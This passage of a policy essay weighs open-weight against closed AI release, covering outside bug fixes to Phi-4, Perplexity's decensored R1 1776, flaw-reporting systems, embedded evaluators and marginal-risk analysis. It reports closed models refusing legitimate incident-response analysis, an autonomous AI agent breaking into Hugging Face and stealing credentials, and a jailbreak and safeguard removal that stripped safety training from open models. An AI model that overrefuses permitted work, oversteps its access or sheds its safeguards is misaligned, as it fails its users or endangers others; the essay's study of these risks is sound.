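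Microsoft later confirmed the cause. After the sentence about Paris, the model gave the end-of-document marker a probability of 72% and the end-of-turn marker 27%. Since the merge, only the end-of-turn marker had stopped the output. Software that always chose the most probable token would therefore run past the end of this answer every time, until it reached its length limit. Microsoft's engineer, who had merged the first fix, later opened a proposal to restore the original setting. The proposal changes a single file and was still open in July 2026, more than a year after ben-ubi had posted the same remedy. People who ignored the official update kept the old bugs but avoided this one, just as people who were slow to update avoided the xz backdoor.

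Phi-4 fits Linus's Law fairly well. Outsiders found the original bugs quickly, and another outsider found a mistake in the repair and a way to correct it. But these were discrete bugs in short text files, the merged changes did not alter the model's weights, and the developer wanted the bugs fixed. If a correction of a few lines can take more than a year even then, developers are unlikely to fix complex safety problems faster.

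### Perplexity's repair of DeepSeek R1

In early 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity made a more ambitious repair. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 avoided many questions that are politically sensitive in China or answered them with official messages. Perplexity retrained the weights to remove this censorship and published the result as R1 1776. The Decoder reported that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, built a system to detect questions about them, and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages, along with factual answers for the model to learn from.

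Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the new model as unbiased and accurate. The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and AI models judged whether the answers were evasive. These were Perplexity's own examples, so both the repair and the test could have missed a censored topic that the company had not thought of.

Independent testing had mixed results. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1 1776 never refused any of the paper's questions, but two AI judges scored its accuracy at only 42% and 38%. AI judges make mistakes, and some of the questions may have been hard for any model, but these scores show that a model can stop refusing without becoming reliable.

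China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, tested the free version. It found more nuanced answers in English to most of the contentious questions but little change in Chinese. The model's Chinese answer about Taiwan still included the claim that the island has been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times". An English-speaking user might therefore have thought the repair had worked.

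Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The full-precision model answered questions on sensitive topics, but a version compressed to 8 bits per weight still refused some of them in line with the Chinese government's position. The small changes from compression seem to have brought back some of the censorship. Many people run compressed copies, so testing only the original can give a false impression of the models they use.

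These testers used different questions and sometimes different versions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Together, the results suggest that Perplexity removed much of the censorship, especially in English, but not all of it.

The repair also did not help people who used DeepSeek's own chatbot. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, describes a later test in which the chatbot responded to a question about China's press freedom ranking with an apology that it had not been trained to answer. In August 2026, Mediaweek's *Study* reported that seven Chinese chatbots had failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time in tests by the company NewsGuard. DeepSeek may not consider such answers a flaw, and Chinese law may prevent it from changing them.

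If a developer won't correct a behaviour in an open-weight model, outsiders can produce a version without it for users to choose, which they can't do with a closed model. R1 1776 is not a true fork by Nobel and colleagues' standard, since Perplexity depended on DeepSeek for the rest of the model, but it still gave users a choice.

Perplexity could change what R1 had learned but could not start again from cleaner training data. Some of the bias in language models may come from the data they were trained on. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents containing Chinese state media material in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on this kind of material to test its effect. They also found that several closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive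 phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates between 3% and almost 10%. Developers who know which documents these are can leave them out of the next training run, but someone with only the finished weights cannot.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Even a good repair does not change existing copies of a model, and Seger and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall those copies even if the model turns out to be harmful. Downstream developers who build on the model also pass its flaws on to their own products. They can bring back flaws that the original developer had fixed, because fine-tuning may undo safety training.

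Ordinary software has some of the same problems. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that downstream developers and users fail to install patches more often than not, even when an open-source licence requires them to. They may not know that their version is out of date or that a patch exists, or the new version may not work with their other software. A company that has tuned a model for its own product has another reason to wait, because it would have to repeat the tuning and testing on the new weights.

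Seger and colleagues also argue that users may not want safety updates. A software update usually makes a program work better or protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Their example is people who use an image generator to make nude art. If the developer releases a version that can't produce nudity, these users have good reason to keep the old one, and perhaps also to keep quiet about other risks they notice in it. Someone who wants to use a model for crime has an even stronger reason.

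Whether a flaw gets repaired therefore depends partly on who suffers from it. Phi-4's nonsense annoyed the people who ran the model, so they wanted it fixed. A company whose AI agent might obey a criminal's hidden instructions would also want a fix. But if a model will write a convincing fraudulent email, the victim is somebody else, and the person running the model may find the flaw useful. In both cases, users of an open model can decide whether to update it, which also protects them from a developer who changes a model badly or without notice.

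Users who install a safety update can still remove its safeguards. In 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that the safeguards of all 21 could be removed. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said current defences did not appear strong enough to guarantee that a model would stay safe once anyone could modify it.

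This is a success for outside scrutiny, since the researchers could test many companies' models in a consistent way. They also published their testing tool, TamperBench, hoping others would improve it. But many people already know about this flaw, and nobody has been able to repair it. Finding it in another model would make little difference to users until someone develops a working defence.

The study does not show that closed models are free of similar weaknesses. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who took part in it, said the weaknesses might not be unique to open models, and called open-weight models essential to research and accountability. The number 21 also doesn't measure how much harm people could do with each modified model. A weak model without safeguards may be no more useful to a criminal than a search engine, but the loss of safeguards would be much more serious in a model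 with dangerous abilities.

### Who receives a report

Before a developer can repair a flaw, someone has to report it. The Phi-4 bugs were easy to report because the finders could discuss them publicly without endangering anyone. Other flaws call for coordinated disclosure. In software security, organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University pass private reports on to the affected developers.

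In 2024 Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which extends this practice to AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea and defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a reportable flaw even if nobody has attacked it.

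Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many researchers didn't know where to send a report. They think this is one reason many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems, had a form with 53 fields, while OpenAI's form for security bugs had seven.

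A short form is easier to complete but may leave out details the recipient needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know the exact model and version, and whether the reporter had used a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open question. Without these details, a recipient may be unable to reproduce the flaw, even if the report is correct.

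Many flaws affect more than one company's models. For example, attack strings that researchers computed on open models also worked on closed models from three companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of flaws on to their competitors, so someone who wants to alert every affected developer has to fill out a different form for each. If they report to only one, users of the other affected models may remain unprotected.

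One proposed solution, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that can send a single report of a flaw to many recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves images of child sexual abuse. If it does involve such images, the form directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Other reporters must answer six questions and can add more detail. The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can process. The reporter can download it or choose where to send it from a list of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

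Several of these organisations have agreed to receive reports in this way, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped to develop the system. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems the testers ran into. But nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could simply add to the backlog of reports, a problem overloaded software maintainers already have.

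Deciding who should receive a report is harder when an open-weight model has many modified copies. The four developer forms in the survey belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each accepts reports only about that company's own systems. Phi-4 soon existed as Microsoft's official version, Unsloth's corrected version and copies that other people had converted for their own software. A fault that a user sees when running one of these copies may come from Microsoft's weights, Unsloth's changes, the conversion or the program that runs the model.

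Someone who finds a flaw in a modified model can narrow down whom to tell by running the same test on the original model. If the flaw appears there too, the report should go to the original developer, but the people who publish modified versions also need to know. If it appears only in the modified version, the report should go to that version's publisher, who may be a company with a security team or someone who uploaded a file a year ago and no longer reads messages. Many users can't run this comparison, and a company may not disclose which model its chatbot uses.

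FLARE-AI suggests who should receive a flaw report based on the model the reporter names. This works well if the reporter knows which original model a copy came from, but less well if the copy has a new name and no documentation. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. Even if a report reached the right people, every publisher who had fine-tuned the old weights would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected ones.

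### From flaws found to users protected

Losses at each of these stages compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders find 90% of an open-weight model's flaws and report half of those, the developer fixes half of the reported flaws, and 40% of users update. Users then get 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.09, or 9%, of the benefit they would have had if the developer had fixed every flaw and everyone had updated.

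The table shows what would happen if one stage became perfect and the others stayed the same.

| Change | Flaws found | Reported | Fixed | Users who update | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 9% |
| Outsiders find every flaw | 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Finders report every flaw they find | 90% | 100% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| The developer fixes every reported flaw | 90% | 50% | 100% | 40% | 18% |
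| Every user updates | 90% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 22.5% |

In this example, unlimited extra searchers could add only one percentage point to the benefit, while better reporting or repair could double it. A closed model with the same reporting and repair rates, whose fixes reached every user, would match the open model's 9% if people found only 36% of its flaws (0.36 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09). If the developer refused to fix a flaw, however, the closed model's users would get no fix, while an outsider such as Perplexity might repair the open model.

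Real flaws differ in ways the calculation ignores. People are probably more likely to report and fix the most serious ones, so users would get more than 9% of the benefit. The average share of users who install an update can also hide large differences between updates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer publishes one update that stops the model from producing nonsense, and 75% of users install it. A second update removes an ability that helps fraudsters but that many honest users also like, and 5% install it. The average is still 40%, but 95% of copies keep the ability that helps fraudsters.

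The calculation also leaves out later models. In the original example, the developer has fixed 22.5% of the flaws, but most users haven't installed the fixes. If the developer carries these fixes over to its next model, everyone who switches to that model will get them. Many users of open models switch when a better one appears, so they may get fixes this way even if they ignored the original update.

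## Open release compared with controlled access

Open release should get credit only for safety beyond what the best alternative would provide. If selected outsiders could find the same flaws in a closed model, publishing the weights would add risk for little benefit. Seger and colleagues expect that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They list several ways for a developer to give outsiders access while keeping control of the model.

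| Method | Who gets in | What they can do | Who can shut them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Eventually, most users | Send prompts and sometimes fine-tune, starting with a smaller version of the model | The developer, which decides when the next stage begins |
| Auditors and red teams | Specialists whom the developer picks | Test a model before its release, often only with prompts | The developer, which can pick someone else next time |
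| Research API | Approved researchers | Fine-tune more freely and perhaps study the model's internals | The developer, which sets the permissions |
| Gated download | Organisations that pass a check | Nearly everything that open release allows | The developer, but only until they have the weights |
| Safety bounty | Any member of the public | Send prompts and report what they find | The developer, which sets the rules and controls the accounts |
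| Open release | Anyone with suitable hardware | Run, study and alter the model | Nobody |

In a staged release, a developer offers successively larger versions of a model through an API and watches how people use each one before offering the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards, it probably shouldn't publish the weights, because anyone with a copy could remove them. One drawback of waiting is that rivals may win customers in the meantime.

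Auditors usually start testing a model before its public release. In an early case, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI launched it. Auditors can do much of this work with prompts alone, but some flaws appear only after fine-tuning. A company's ordinary fine-tuning service may limit which training examples it accepts. Research APIs would give trusted outsiders more freedom, depending on what their work requires.

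With a gated download, the developer sends the weights to particular people, who run the model on their own machines. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers check recipients' past activities and funding, and put a unique fingerprint in each copy to trace leaks. But a single leak turns a gated download into an open release. Meta meant its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but in March 2023, within days of its release, the weights were circulating freely. Kapoor and colleagues cite this case as evidence that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

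The formula for the chance that at least one searcher finds a flaw, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200. Gated downloads may therefore suit a small group, but a developer can't safely use them to reach the large and varied crowd that complex safety problems seem to require.

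Bounties reach more people but give them less access. OpenAI's first attempt produced few new findings, and Seger and colleagues say it is unclear how much testers lose by working through an API. They suggest that companies could identify the best bounty hunters, vet them and give them deeper access. This combination is probably the strongest alternative to open release, because strangers could prove their ability with prompts and then do work that needs the weights.

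### Where controlled access falls short

An auditor who can only send prompts has to infer how a model might behave outside her tests. If she draws 10,000 prompts at random from a large collection and none produces a dangerous answer, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts from that collection would. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and some alter the model first. Tse and colleagues therefore describe ordinary tests of inputs and outputs as only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

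Researchers using an API may not know how the models they are comparing differ. Seger and colleagues mention a team that wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. The team left out a comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT model families because it couldn't tell whether this training was the only difference between them.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and others, argues that auditors also need access to a model's weights and internal activity, and to information about the training data, the methods and the developer's own tests so that they know where to look. Most open-weight releases fully provide only the access to weights and internal activity. The paper recommends deeper access for auditors rather than publication, and suggests that technical, physical and legal safeguards could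 keep the weights secure during audits.

A company's terms of use may forbid people without a special arrangement from testing a model's safeguards, because this involves trying to make the model misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they carried out such tests or published the results. Several companies had programmes for approved researchers, but the paper argued that these represented too few communities, had too little funding and depended too much on the companies.

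The paper proposed that companies offer a legal and technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and followed the disclosure rules. They would also protect these people's accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers or by offering a proper appeal.

A safe harbour would let more people test closed models without putting any weights at risk. It wouldn't help researchers who need the weights, though, and the company would still have to tell real researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. Someone who tests an open-weight model on her own computer has no account to lose, although she still has to obey the law and the model's licence.

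Even deep access may not make auditors independent. Seger and colleagues worry that a developer will choose an "easy" or "friendly" auditor, who is less likely to expose something embarrassing. Favouritism can also arise unintentionally, because a company with more requests than it can handle may turn to people it already knows. Seger and colleagues also describe "independence by permissions", in which outsiders do good independent research but the developer determines its direction through the access it grants. Researchers may not know what access to ask for, and a developer has little incentive to tell them everything it suspects about its own model.

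One proposal is for governments to require audits of large and potentially dangerous models, and to require companies to respond to the findings. A body representing several interests could decide which researchers get access. The company would then no longer make that choice, but some applicants would still be turned down, and people who don't yet know whether they will find anything would be the least likely to apply.

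Researchers don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, but the developer doesn't have to respond to what they find. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a week-long test in which the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6. The model's output included instructions for making bombs and nerve gas. Mindgard said it had told Moonshot about the jailbreak but had heard nothing back.

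### Evaluators inside the companies

Closed developers gave their most ambitious answer to these criticisms in September 2026. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. Evaluators can examine this information and publish evidence and conclusions instead.

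According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

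Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

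These terms came out of a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose what evaluators could not see.

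METR's staff and people who download an open-weight model have access to different information. Anyone with an open-weight model can study its architecture, while Anthropic does not show METR the architecture of its own models. But the weights contain no record of a company's incidents or of how it decided that a model was safe enough to release. Embedded evaluators may therefore find flaws in a company's conduct that outsiders with the weights could not find, however many of them looked, but may miss some flaws in the model that a larger group would notice.

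The small number of evaluators is an obvious weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the arrangement but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

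OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the company would treat this phase as a step towards employee-level access.

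Both companies made these promises voluntarily and chose their own evaluators, so Seger and colleagues' worry about friendly auditors still applies. But METR's right to challenge redactions publicly makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a disagreement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what can happen when people who need a model's help have not obtained access in advance. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the platform's machines, then stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible, but the attack turned out to have come from OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

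Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its log, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

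The team used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, the attacker's data and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" needed more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run before an incident, and added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

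Controlled access might have solved part of the problem. After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations fuller use of its models for security work. If Hugging Face had belonged to such a programme beforehand, it might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. A small firm that has never heard of these programmes can't count on being admitted during an attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued that American companies should keep their safeguards but get better at deciding who gets which capabilities.

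None of this is evidence for Linus's Law, because Hugging Face's staff were using GLM-5.2 for defence, not looking for flaws in it. They needed a model that would analyse attack commands, and such a model could also help an attacker. They did find a flaw in the closed models, whose safeguards had blocked legitimate work, but they found it as ordinary API customers and reported it to the companies.

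### Marginal risk

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* But a definition doesn't establish how much more risk they carry. Some of the harm that people do with open models would have happened anyway, with closed models or older tools. Kapoor and colleagues call the additional harm the marginal risk, and propose six steps for assessing it.

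An analyst starts by naming a specific threat and the people likely to carry it out. She then works out how much harm it already causes without open models, and what defences exist against it. Next she looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, and considers how easily defenders could respond to any increase. Finally, she states her assumptions and what she is unsure about.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that fraudsters succeed 1,000 times a year without AI. With an open model they would succeed 1,300 times, but better filters would stop 100 of the extra frauds. The marginal risk of open release, compared with no AI, is therefore 200 frauds a year. Now suppose the developer could instead offer the model only through an API, and that fraudsters who got past its safeguards would commit 150 extra frauds a year despite the filters. Compared with API access, open release adds only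 50. People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about the size of the risk if they compare open release with different alternatives.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of these steps. They then applied the steps to two threats as of early 2024. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators could run on a phone or laptop, people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and victims had already suffered. They thought the marginal risk was low for AI that searches software for vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same AI, and there was no known case of criminals successfully using open models in this way.

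The judgement about software has become dated. Kapoor and colleagues said it depended on defenders continuing to have better tools than attackers and investing in using them, and on better models not greatly changing that balance. Models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities, and maintainers have struggled to keep up. The method still works, but an analyst using it today would have to start from different facts.

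In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a rougher figure of about six months for AI in general and predicts that the gap will stay that size. A 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These estimates measure different things, so they don't show how quickly the gap has changed.

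If the institute is right, defenders with early access to the best closed models have four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model. That head start is useful, but it may be too short for defenders to finish their repairs. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers, though the true share may be somewhat higher.

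Developers of closed models also have more control over them, which the lag doesn't measure. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards on closed models fail too, but their developers have some chance of noticing and responding, which the developer of an open-weight model normally lacks.

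Comparing each new open model only with the previous one can hide a growing risk. If each release increases the expected harm by 5%, every increase may seem acceptable, but after ten releases the expected harm is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative effect as well as the marginal risk of the latest release.

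Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't determine whether a developer should release a model. It doesn't weigh the added harm against the benefits of openness, or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. It also covers only threats that somebody has thought of. This last limit is a problem for both sides, because the arguments for open scrutiny and for caution are both strongest for flaws that nobody has thought of.

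### Openness that depends on tested capability

Several proposals would set different rules for different models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model only as far as tests show is safe. They point out that there is no common standard, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

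Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed version with three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, because the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards. It would limit a yellow-zone model to staged release, gated access or an API, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. The developer has to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, rather than rely on a test of the model as it stands. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of tested capability than a closed one.

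The right zone for a model also depends on how well society can cope with its risks. For instance, a model's knowledge of biology is less of a threat if DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences, so the model could move from yellow to green without any change to its weights. It could also move to red if somebody discovers a dangerous ability after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

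Z.AI, one of the organisations behind this framework, has tried such an approach with GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. According to the framework, vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a developer can use controlled access as a step towards open release.

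People disagree about whether developers or governments should act before serious harm occurs. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments respond strongly to a first disaster but resist preparing for one, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers where the first disaster would be too late. It considers criminal hacking with open models recoverable, even if it cost billions of dollars. It is less sure about biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that AI might go from making them slightly easier to making them vastly more effective before anyone has had a warning. Özcan and colleagues, however, argue that models are improving so fast that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

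Another objection to tiered access is that it admits vetted partners first, and vetting favours people with institutional affiliations, qualifications and a record of similar work. That may be sensible for security, but such people are likely to search in similar ways, and extra searchers who use the same method add little. Under a tiered system, the newcomers who studied refusal in open chat models might have had to explain what they expected to find before they could begin.

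How much this exclusion matters depends on how long it lasts. With GLM-5.3, anyone shut out of the early tests could examine the weights later, so the exclusion mainly delayed them. With a model that stays in the red zone, newcomers would never get that chance unless the developer ran a bounty they could enter or a research API open to people without an institutional affiliation.
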